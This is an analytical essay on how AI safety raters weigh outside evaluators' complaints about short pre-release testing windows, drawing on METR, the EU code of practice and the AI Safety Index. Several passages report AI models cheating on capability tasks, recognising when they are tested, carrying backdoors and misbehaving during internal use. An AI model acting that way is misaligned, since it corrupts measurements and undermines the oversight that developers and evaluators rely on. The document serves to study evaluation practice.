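Most other pairs involve different evaluators. In November 2025, METR had two weeks with OpenAI's Codex-Max, while the British institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR wanted to know how long a task the model could complete on its own, and a government institute with different tests and staff may need more or less time. Readers therefore cannot credit OpenAI or fault Anthropic for the difference without knowing what each evaluator was trying to do.

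Raters should also check whether several reports of a short window come from one source. Charnock and colleagues give a figure of less than a week for Apollo's and the British institute's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they cite Anthropic for it, so their paper does not independently confirm Anthropic's disclosure.

### Short compared with a written norm

If a written norm already sets how long is long enough, the rater doesn't have to choose a comparison. Two documents give a length for outside evaluations, and both give 20 business days, or about four weeks.

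The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the better known. It helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as a model that makes serious cyberattacks much easier. In Appendix 3.4, companies that sign the code promise their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The appendix gives an example: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and for most ways of testing.

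The promise of adequate time covers the developer's own teams in Appendix 3.4 and independent evaluators in Appendix 3.5. So a developer does not satisfy the code just because its own staff had months with the model while an outside evaluator had three days.

However, the code gives 20 days only as an example that suits "most" cases, and the right length depends on the risk and on how new the testing method is. The code also excuses a developer from outside evaluation when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or when it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. To claim the first exemption, the developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A small update might therefore need no outside testing.

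Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. The Commission accepts the code as a way for signatories to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and companies that do not sign can demonstrate it in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties behind the code. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received additional questions.

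The code appeared on 10 July 2025, the same day METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of breaking a norm that did not exist when it planned the test. For models released since August 2026, it is reasonable to ask whether the developer broke the norm, although given the qualifications, a 15-day test alone would not prove a breach.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, set the other norm in AEF-1, its standard for outside assessments. As miclchen quotes it, "At least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". Like the European drafters, the forum allowed for exceptions, in its case by writing "often". It also limited the sentence to substantially novel systems, which describes GPT-4 better than Codex-Max.

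AEF-1 has no legal force over developers. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a framework of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, and in practice it binds the evaluators who adopt it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, promises to disclose its access window and explain how too little access or time probably affected its judgement of the risk. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Evaluators know best how long their work takes, but they also benefit from a norm that gives them more time. A rater can therefore use the number as expert advice but should not treat it as a neutral finding.

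Both norms refer to the stages of an evaluator's work and not to lead time, so the working period is the natural one to compare with them. By that measure, METR's 16 business days with GPT-5 fall short. However, the stages include designing the tests, and METR had designed most of its tests before it received the model. If those earlier days count, METR had more than 20. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI met the norm, even for the evaluation with the longest documented lead time in miclchen's list of recent models.

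### Short compared with what the question needs

An evaluator that calls its time short usually means that it could not finish what it wanted to do. METR's standard time horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks. Seven days with GPT-4.5 was the bare minimum for it, and two weeks with Codex-Max was enough for a basic version. METR had time to complete the measurement on o3 but expected more elicitation to raise the scores. It could therefore reasonably call its three weeks with o3 short, even though it had been given only one week with GPT-4.5 two months earlier.

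An evaluator needs more precision when a model is closer to a dangerous level of capability. METR estimated Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. When it counted all successful cheating as legitimate and excluded seven defective tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also projected how capable OpenAI's models might become by April 2026, on pessimistic assumptions, and got 13 hours 25 minutes. It considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. With that margin, an error of several hours would not have changed its conclusion, and two more weeks of elicitation probably wouldn't have either. If the estimate had been 18 hours, two more weeks would have been far too short.

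Whether a week of testing is short depends on what the evaluator was asked to find out, so a rater needs to know that before calling the window inadequate. Some questions require tests that nobody has built yet, which is why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with the same model and may have found that enough for tests it had ready.

More time can also make a model look safer. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time and resources reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators can repeat tests and correct mistakes. In METR's review of Codex-Max, for example, confirming 14 cases of cheating lowered the model's estimated ability by about an hour. A rushed evaluation can therefore err against the developer, although incomplete elicitation usually errs in the developer's favor.

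### What the number of days leaves out

Two evaluators with the same number of days can do very different amounts of work, partly because a developer may change the model during testing. METR had eight business days between its first checkpoint of Codex-Max and its preliminary report. But it had the checkpoint that OpenAI later called final for only five of them, and two remained after OpenAI warned of a possible bug. SecureBio had 14 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the final report, but had versions close to the finished product for only five.

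Work on an early checkpoint can still be useful. METR used the early version of Codex-Max to find the defective tasks, and 11 of the 31 reasoning transcripts it took from one test collection came from that version. It also ran the early version three times and the later version twice on each of two long programming projects. Both versions failed every time, which made it less likely that METR had missed a sudden jump in ability between them. For a rater, the effective length of the evaluation is somewhere between the last two days and the full eight.

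Depth of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues divide it into three levels. Black-box access, the lowest, sometimes includes the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the internals fully and train the model further. By this classification, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI gave it the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without guardrails.

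Deeper access can save time. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind an answer may need fewer repeated runs to measure how often the model would give it. But access to internals also creates new work, which may take the evaluator longer. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, and suggest deeper access for models that are a bigger advance over their predecessors.

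Information from the developer can replace some testing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the organisation's GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward" and partly credits a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. For Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. Without that assurance, METR would have had to search for such techniques itself, and could never have been certain that it had searched long enough. However, METR did not independently verify OpenAI's statements, so the time saved depends on trusting them.

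Evaluation reports often omit the number of staff, although it can matter more than the number of days. Over two weeks, three people provide 30 working days and 30 people provide 300. In addition to METR's evaluation of GPT-5, a Microsoft team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks trying to make the model misbehave. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was not independent, but few outside evaluators could assemble a team that large. An evaluator with a small team may run short of time for reasons the developer cannot control. The European code accounts for this by letting a developer rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff.

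Computing budgets also limit how much an evaluator can test. An evaluator that can run hundreds of attempts in parallel may finish in a day what would otherwise take weeks, unless the developer restricts how many requests it can send. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt at a task, the highest budget METR had used up to then. Part of the increase only compensated for a technical difference in how METR had to connect to the model. Results improved only modestly beyond five million tokens, so extra computing power would have helped METR little.

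Prepared tests probably save the most time. METR ran Codex-Max on 170 tasks from three existing collections and had already estimated how long each would take a human, mostly by paying people to do them, so neither creating the tasks nor making the estimates had to fit into the two weeks. This advantage shrinks as models improve. By late 2025, METR reported that most of the tasks behind its original time horizon calculations took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them, so it was building longer ones. Evaluators may therefore need more days to test a much stronger model than they needed for its predecessor, even with the same access.

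## How raters have used the remarks

One way to find out whether remarks about short testing time affect ratings is to trace evidence about testing time from its collection by a rater to the final grade. The easiest rating to trace is the *AI Safety Index*, a report card on AI developers published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes the survey that the institute sent to companies, their answers, and the evidence that reviewers saw before grading.

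### From evidence to grade

The index grades developers in six domains. One of them, Risk Assessment, covers how companies tested their current flagship model, and its six indicators include "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing". The institute lists "the level and duration of access" as relevant evidence for this indicator, along with who the evaluators were, whether the developer paid them and whether they could publish. It says the strength of a company's practice depends on how comprehensive the tests were, how deep the access went and how much autonomy the evaluators had. Neither this second list nor the domain's grading scale, on which a B corresponds to "limited external review" and a C to "little external input", includes duration. Reviewers may therefore consider testing time but are not required to.

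Most of the index's evidence on testing time comes from the companies. In the survey, each company reports the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release, choosing one of five answers: less than a week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks. The answer does not show how long that evaluator worked or how much access the others had. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI answered "more than two weeks", although SecureBio's assessment lasted eight days. Both can be true if another evaluator had longer access.

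The survey answers are too coarse to settle the disagreement about o3, since OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks both fall under "more than two weeks". No survey question covers whether the evaluator considered the time sufficient. A company could volunteer that in a text box but would have little reason to.

The institute's staff then compile grading sheets with a column for each company. The column for OpenAI's GPT-5 gives the survey answer and links to the part of METR's report that describes its access. A neighbouring column summarises what the European Union's code of practice requires, including adequate "time" for outside evaluators. The summary leaves out the code's example of 20 business days, so a reviewer who did not know the code could not tell from the sheet that two to three weeks falls short of that example. The institute presents the code as context and lets reviewers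 apply their own standards.

Eight experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several governance specialists, reviewed the evidence for the December edition. Each gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise, and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade. It keeps individual grades confidential.

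An outsider therefore cannot calculate how much a remark about testing time changed a company's grade, but can estimate how much it could have. Suppose every reviewer gave the six Risk Assessment indicators equal weight, and a remark led all of them to lower a company's mark on outside testing by a full letter, or one grade point. The domain score would fall by a sixth of a point, about 0.17, and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.03. A remark would rarely lower the mark that much, since time is only one part of the evidence on outside testing. But a drop of 0.03 can still change the published letter grade when a company is close to a boundary, as OpenAI's results show.

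### OpenAI in three editions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) came out in July 2025, three months after METR's remark about o3. Its survey already had a section on outside testing before release, which OpenAI answered for o3. In the published answers, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as evaluators, and reported that the longest access lasted more than two weeks. METR's remark, the best-known one about testing time, therefore concerns a test that was part of the index's evidence, but the survey covered testing time with a single answer that does not include METR's reservations.

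In December, OpenAI answered for GPT-5 and again reported more than two weeks of testing time. It received a B (3.00) in Risk Assessment and a C+ (2.31) overall. Reviewers credited it with a wider and more detailed risk assessment than its competitors'. They also recommended more channels for independent audit but didn't mention how long its evaluators had.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assessed GPT-5.5. Its summary lists "strong external testing" among OpenAI's strengths and attributes the company's current lead in Risk Assessment partly to its work with a diverse group of outside testers. OpenAI's grade in that domain still fell from B to C+, but Anthropic's fell by the same amount, so the cause was probably not specific to OpenAI. Reviewers complained that no company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps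 people do something harmful, and that almost none had secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03, to 2.28. The scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give this as a C, although one passage of the report calls it a C+. A C is consistent with the institute's own scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3. The fall is about as large as the greatest effect estimated above for a time remark. That is a coincidence, since OpenAI's grades changed in several domains, but it shows that a change of this size can be enough to lower a developer's letter grade.

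OpenAI reported more than two weeks of testing in all three editions, so longer testing cannot explain why reviewers came to regard its outside testing as a strength. The number and variety of evaluators are a better explanation. For GPT-5.5, the company named eight organisations, although one of them, METR, had not directly evaluated the model. OpenAI said METR had limited capacity and was prioritising a broader pilot with the company. A reviewer who skimmed the list could easily have credited OpenAI with a METR evaluation that did not take place, or blamed it for METR's choice not to do one.

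None of the reviewer comments published in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions cites an evaluator's remark about short testing time. The institute publishes only a selection and summary of what reviewers wrote, so a reviewer may still have considered METR's remarks.

The institute came closest to commenting on testing time in the December edition, when it advised xAI to allow "more pre-deployment testing for future models" than it had for Grok 4. Yet xAI had reported more than five weeks of outside access, the longest of any company. The recommendation may refer to the range of tests or to xAI's own testing, or reviewers may have given little weight to a long period with evaluators whom xAI did not name.

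Testing time seems to have counted for little in the December grades. In Risk Assessment, xAI scored 1.18 with more than five weeks for outside evaluators, Google DeepMind 2.68 with three to five weeks, and OpenAI 3.00 with two to three. Anthropic scored highest, at 3.18, and gave no duration, though the grading sheet includes the date the British institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5, a week before the launch. Among these four companies, shorter testing time went with a higher grade. A sensible reviewer wouldn't reward short testing, so the pattern must come from the other evidence, such as how much detail each company published about its own tests.

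### Raters that work differently

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading developers do to prevent catastrophes. When it began in 2024, there were few publicly known cases of evaluators testing a model before release, so whether they got access at all was a more pressing question than how long they had. A remark about short testing time could in principle have changed the project's assessment, because an evaluator's account of a test is evidence of the developer's conduct. But the Future of Life Institute dates the project's last update to 15 September 2025, which was after METR's remarks on o3 but before Apollo refused, in February 2026, to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A reader today may take the lack of any penalty for Opus 4.6 as approval, although the model did not exist at the time of the last update.

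SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer says which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators but leaves the grading to the panel. In December 2025, OpenAI's framework scored 2.55, a C+, between Anthropic's 2.65 and Google DeepMind's 2.45. These grades are for what companies promise, so if a framework guaranteed evaluators four weeks and METR then reported getting two, the broken promise would count under Risk Assessment rather than against the framework. For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to look at "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

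A company's framework could lose marks for not promising evaluators any testing time, and an evaluator's remark about short testing time might draw a reviewer's attention to the omission. The remark would then affect the grade without being evidence about the framework.

Stanford's transparency index scores developers on what they disclose, so a remark about short testing time can count in a developer's favor. If METR publishes the remark on its own website, the developer has disclosed nothing new and its score should stay the same. If the developer prints the remark in its system card, along with the number of days METR had, its score could rise on any indicator that covers outside testing. A high transparency score therefore does not show that evaluators had enough time.

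### Ranking three developers by testing time

When a rater turns testing time into a score, the longest times can be ones that no evaluator has publicly confirmed. In its December 2025 data, the Future of Life Institute recorded the longest access evaluators had as more than two and up to three weeks for OpenAI, more than three and up to five for Google DeepMind, and more than five for xAI. OpenAI named its evaluators, and METR's published report on GPT-5 confirms three weeks. Google DeepMind and xAI named none of theirs, so no evaluator had publicly confirmed either figure.

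The simplest ranking uses the testing times that companies report. Another uses only times that an evaluator has confirmed, and leaves out companies with none. A stricter rater might keep every company in the ranking but count unconfirmed time as zero.

| Developer | Longest access it reported | Rank by its own report | Rank by confirmed time | Rank if unconfirmed time is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
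| xAI | Over 5 weeks | 1 | Not ranked | Joint last |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 5 weeks | 2 | Not ranked | Joint last |
| OpenAI | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 | 1, with no competitor | 1 |

OpenAI moves from last place to first, although the tests have not changed. Accepting every answer rewards a company for claims that nobody can check. Counting unconfirmed time as zero treats Google DeepMind as if it had allowed no outside testing, although its technical report describes such testing at some length. Using only confirmed time avoids both problems but leaves only one company to rank.

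A rater could also give partial credit for unconfirmed weeks. Suppose OpenAI gets full credit for METR's three weeks, while the other two get a fraction *q* of the time they reported. Taking four weeks for Google DeepMind, the middle of its range, and five for xAI, the bottom of its range, the scores are:

OpenAI = 3, Google DeepMind = 4*q*, xAI = 5*q*.

If *q* is above 0.75, the order matches the companies' own reports. Between 0.6 and 0.75, OpenAI passes Google DeepMind but stays behind xAI. Below 0.6, OpenAI comes first. If xAI's evaluators actually had ten weeks, OpenAI would overtake xAI only below 0.3. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how much the rater trusts companies' statements, and hardly at all on how long anyone tested.

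Even the ranking by self-report is uncertain. If METR kept its access to GPT-5 for the full 28 days before release, OpenAI could have chosen "more than three weeks" and tied with Google DeepMind.

The next edition's data, from July 2026, would change the result again. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind stated a duration, and both chose more than two weeks, so they would tie. xAI did not return the survey and would drop out. By then Google DeepMind had named three of its evaluators, including Apollo Research, so its answer was easier to check, although it reported a shorter time than before.

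xAI's answers show why confirmation matters. In the July 2025 survey it said that it had commissioned no independent outside tests before release. Five months later it reported the longest access of all, for a newer model. A company can certainly start outside testing in that time, but readers have only its word. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, gave an even less useful answer that July. It reported more than three weeks of access, declined to name the evaluators, and wrote that it "intend[s] to share" the model with them, which leaves it unclear whether any testing had happened. On the survey's figures alone, it would have ranked above OpenAI.

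The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also says that it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences even though companies control what they disclose. Its best defence in this case is that it never ranked companies by testing time. The reviewers saw a duration alongside the evaluators' names, the depth of access and the terms of publication, so they could discount an unsupported figure. xAI's D in Risk Assessment suggests that they were not much impressed by a long, unconfirmed testing period.

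### The penalty for openness

A rater who deducts marks for time remarks can penalise a developer for letting evaluators speak. Suppose two developers each release ten models and give evaluators too little time with four of them. The first lets its evaluators publish, and they complain about all four. The second keeps its evaluators' names and findings private. A rater who counts complaints finds four against the first developer and none against the second, though both rushed the same number of evaluations, and would still find none against the second if it had rushed all ten.

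Something like this could happen with the companies in the December index. METR's report on GPT-5 gave reviewers an evaluator's own account of its access, and METR was free to complain in it. An unnamed evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have been just as unhappy with its three to five weeks, but reviewers had no statement from it. Google DeepMind summarised the outside findings in its own report and made the final decision on what to include.

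The survey for the July 2026 edition asked about a different kind of timing, namely whether outside tests took place before or after the company put the model into broad internal use. OpenAI answered that they finished afterwards. The Future of Life Institute called this a gap in OpenAI's practice and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing and received no such recommendation, although their outside tests may have finished just as late. The report also calls OpenAI the only company to have disclosed this timing, but the same edition's grading sheet lists Meta's tests as finished before broad internal use.

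The criticism of OpenAI may well be right, since a model can cause harm inside a company before the public uses it. But comparing OpenAI with companies that kept quiet is a problem, because a developer that sees a competitor lose marks for answering honestly has a reason not to answer next time.

Payment for evaluators raises the same problem. Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays outside evaluators and that their pay never depends on their conclusions. In December, the institute recommended that the company ensure evaluators were not "selectively chosen and compensated". In July 2026, reviewers listed payment by Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a limit on evaluators' independence. This time they also criticised other companies for disclosing too little about evaluators' independence and freedom to publish, and that criticism reduces the advantage of disclosing nothing.

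The index has other features that work against the penalty. Its indicator on outside testing gives developers credit for naming evaluators and letting them publish, which also exposes developers to remarks about short testing time. In December, reviewers praised Z.ai for allowing evaluators to publish without the company's approval. The index also has a separate domain for information sharing, where OpenAI scored a B that month and xAI a C. OpenAI was recognized for strong external testing in 2026, which suggests that this company, at least, gained more from openness about evaluators than it lost from METR's remark. The remark can do more harm when a rater lists only bad news and gives no credit for openness.

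The institute also says in its own defence that it often cannot distinguish a company that discloses poorly from one that behaves poorly. Its survey lets companies supply missing information, and the July 2026 version added questions about evaluators' financial and commercial ties to the developer. This change may improve the evidence on independence, but it does less for the evidence on testing time, because the question about duration stayed the same and three of the five companies that returned the survey did not answer it.

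### Counting one remark twice

A rater can also give a remark about short testing time too much weight when it appears in several documents. As many as five documents refer to the same short period in which METR tested o3. METR's report mentioned it first, TechCrunch wrote about it, Briefly reposted the TechCrunch article, and OpenAI gave the length of the test in its system card. OpenAI's answer to the July 2025 survey probably refers to that test too.

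A rater who counts the same remark more than once can greatly overestimate the probability that a release was rushed. Suppose a rater believes that one release in five is rushed, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a remark about short testing time is twice as probable after a rushed release as after an unrushed one, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. One remark changes the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%. If the rater finds one evaluator's remark in the evaluator's report, a news article and a system card, and treats each as new evidence, the rater doubles the odds three times. The odds become 8 to 4, and the probability about 67%.

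Multiplying the ratios is correct only when each document would give the rater new information even if they already knew whether the release was rushed. A news article that quotes METR fails this test because a journalist may repeat METR's published remark whatever the developer did. The Financial Times report on OpenAI's testing partly passes because it relied on eight people, at least some of whom probably had no part in METR's work.

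Repeated remarks can still help a rater confirm how long a test lasted. OpenAI reports two to three weeks for GPT-5 and METR reports three, so the rater can be more confident of the length. But both reports give the same fact, and their agreement doesn't settle how strongly that fact suggests that OpenAI rushed.

The grading sheets offer some protection against double counting. The institute says it preferred companies' own documents to secondary reporting wherever possible. It also puts all the evidence for one company and one indicator in the same cell, so a reviewer can see that METR's report and the survey answer describe the same test. But the same remark may also affect how a reviewer judges other indicators in the domain, such as how well the developer drew out dangerous capabilities or whether anyone independent reviewed its evaluations. Because reviewers give one grade for the whole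 domain, nobody can check whether they counted the remark more than once.

Anyone who combines several ratings faces the same problem on a larger scale, because the raters use one another's material. The AI Safety Index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in its existential safety domain, and includes safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that produces the transparency index. If two of these raters mark a company down, they may have reached the same view independently, or one may have relied on the other's material. A reader can find out only by tracing each low grade to its evidence, and the institute's published sheets make this possible down to the level of a domain.

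## Does a short window show that a release was rushed?

A developer rushes a release if it keeps to its planned date while safety questions it considers relevant are still open. Testing time alone doesn't determine whether a release was rushed, since a company might answer those questions in four days or launch with one still open after four months of testing.

No developer knows everything about a model, so "relevant" needs a limit. A question is relevant if some plausible answer would lead the developer to delay the release, restrict it or add safeguards. METR could not determine GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon to the hour, but no likely value would have changed METR's view of the risk, so OpenAI did not rush by launching without an exact figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the risks the company tracks, includes a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI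 released a model without knowing whether the model had reached that level, it would leave open a question it had itself called relevant.

Because the definition relies on the developer's own standard, a company that asks few questions before a release can hardly count as rushing. It may still be careless, and a rater can rate it lower for that, but giving evaluators more time would not make the company more careful.

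Suppose a rater wants to conclude from METR's remark about o3 that OpenAI rushed the release. The argument needs four premises:

1. METR's remark gives a true account of how long it had.
2. That time was too short for the question METR was trying to answer.
3. OpenAI set the limit, and METR's own capacity did not.
4. Nothing else that OpenAI knew filled the gap.

If all four are true, and OpenAI regarded METR's question as relevant, then OpenAI rushed o3. The remark is good evidence of how long METR had to test o3, but much weaker evidence of the rest.

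### Is the remark accurate?

An evaluator has some incentive to describe its testing time as short, because this excuses weak results and may get it more time with the next model. Its figure for the length of testing can also conflict with the developer's, as it did for o3.

But a false claim about dates would be easy to catch. The developer knows when it gave access, often reads the evaluator's text before publication, and can publish its own figure. An evaluator that exaggerated might also not be invited back. For o3, OpenAI's figure of 15 days and METR's figure of three weeks are both shorter than the 20 business days in the European code, so the rater can accept either.

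Mistakes are more likely when someone else describes the testing time, for instance by assuming that the "days" in the Financial Times report refer to METR's testing. If the rater has read the remark in the evaluator's own report, it is reasonable to give it a 95% probability of being accurate.

### Was the time too short for the question?

Evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run public benchmarks and try known ways of prompting the model, but they usually cannot design a new test, build a scaffold to suit the model or repeat a run that failed. With more time they can do all three, and repeat a test often enough to tell a real effect from chance. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank paper on models that recognise tests, says that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI lack the time and access they need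 for rigorous testing.

METR's six days with o1-preview in 2024 fit this description, since a second week would probably have raised the model's score.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR said it could not get a robust measurement because the model cheated, and did not mention a lack of time. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored the cheating, and the lower figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

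More attempts at the same tasks would have narrowed the interval of 5 to 40 hours, but they would not have settled how to score the cheating. The scoring choice also mattered more, since the two ways of scoring give estimates at least 24 times apart, while the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. METR could not solve this by discarding the attempts that involved cheating, because that left it with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

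A longer project might still have helped. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks affect how often a model cheats. With a few months, it could have reworded the tasks, fixed the flaws that the model exploited and tested again. But it could also do much of that work between evaluations, using public models, so the fact that the work wasn't done does not show that OpenAI should have delayed the release.

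Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem, since they could keep behaving well through another two weeks of the same tests. To address this, Apollo Research (2026) calls for deeper access, including white-box access.

Deeper access can also save an evaluator some runs, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company unable to spare more weeks could offer it instead. It is only a partial substitute, because an evaluator in a hurry may have no time to study extra information about the model, and some flaws are very hard to find through black-box access even with the full training data. These include backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how the model behaves.

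When an evaluator cites both limited time and limited access, it is unclear whether more time would have helped. METR's remark about o3 is stronger evidence than most that it would have, because METR said it expected better performance with more elicitation. For a typical remark, a rater might assign a 70% probability that the time was too short to answer the question.

### Who set the limit?

An evaluator can run short of time because it has too few staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that few organisations are qualified to assess developers from the inside. Those that take on such work may have to move staff away from pre-release tests. When METR tried an embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, it sent one person for three weeks. An evaluator that can spare two people for two weeks may describe its time as limited even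 if the developer would have allowed a month.

An evaluator's small staff does not always excuse the developer. Suppose a test would take one person 60 working days. Six people can finish it in 10, while three need 20. If the developer releases the model after 10 days, the team of three will be halfway through, and could correctly blame either its own size or the release date. To judge whether the developer rushed, the rater needs to know whether the developer would have waited if the evaluator had asked.

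Developers sometimes agree to give more time. In July and August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate how its models had behaved in a security incident. They had planned to spend two days. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report, and the work took six days in all.

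A developer can more easily extend an investigation of a past incident than a test before a launch. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains that pre-release tests need the final or nearly final model, so any time spent on them delays the release. OpenAI's flexibility in the summer therefore doesn't show that it would have given METR another week with o3.

The developer may also have a good reason to start the tests late. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly over 20 business days, so an evaluator that starts early may test something quite different from the product. To give evaluators four weeks, a developer must either let them test an early version or delay the release of the finished model. If it does neither, evaluators get the right version for only a short time. Refusing to wait may be a sign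 of haste, but it may also be sensible when the update is small.

Evaluators rarely publish enough about their staffing or negotiations for a rater to distinguish between these explanations. But developers control the release date, which slightly favors the premise, so 60% is a fair illustrative figure.

### What else did the developer know?

A developer that cut an evaluator's work short may still have learned what it needed to know from another source. Developers can point to their own tests, to the model's similarity to earlier ones, and to a staged release, in which they watch how a few people use the model before offering it to everyone.

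A developer's staff know the model well and can start testing it before outsiders have access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. It considers them particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold of dangerous capability. If internal tests indicate that a model is far below that threshold, the developer may know enough to release it when the outside evaluator has barely started.

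Internal tests can also be hurried or wrong. Apollo Research has the impression that developers' alignment work during model development is already very rushed and under-resourced. Apollo plans to assess training as an outside party, so it benefits if people believe this, but internal tests have missed serious problems. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus. The company's automated tests detected no severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated cyberattack. A single METR assessor at Anthropic also found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring.

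Similarity to earlier models is a better defence for small updates than for large advances. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues accept that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update.

METR had no robust measurement of its own for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research work. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR could therefore answer the question that mattered for the release without knowing the model's exact time horizon.

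This method's weakness is that it relies on the developer's scores and on the assumption that progress has continued at its usual rate. It is least reliable for models that break the trend, which are the ones that most need testing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the case for staged release. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and improved the model and its monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had observed no serious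 failure of the safeguards.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers also need monitored use and the ability to pause. If that is right, two weeks of careful use might reveal more than another two weeks of METR's tests.

However, OpenAI's example concerns limited use inside the company, where OpenAI could stop the trial and change the model. Pausing is harder once millions of people depend on a model, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. Monitoring can also reveal a problem too late. If it is still unknown whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, the first clear sign from monitoring may be a real attempt.

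A staged release also leaves the question open on the launch date, so it appears rushed. The developer can reply that the question matters for general release but not for a small trial. That reply is reasonable if the developer actually runs a small trial. If it opens the model to everyone on the first day, it has only postponed answering the question. OpenAI does not propose dropping the earlier tests, which it calls "essential".

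The developer may also never have considered the evaluator's question relevant. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by a research centre at Harvard, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

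Companies may have quietly fixed some of those problems and may have thought others were not worth fixing. A rater therefore cannot assume that the developer shared the evaluator's concerns. A company that ignores outside findings would not be rushing by the definition above, but it would deserve a different and probably harsher criticism.

For these reasons, the last premise is the hardest for an outsider to judge. Someone who knows little about the developer's own evidence might give it a 50% chance of being true.

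### How the doubts combine

Each of these percentages has to assume that the premises before it are true, because the premises are connected. An evaluator that really needed more time is more likely to have asked for it, for example, and its request would make the developer more clearly responsible for the limit. With that condition, the rater can multiply:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.1995, or about 20%.

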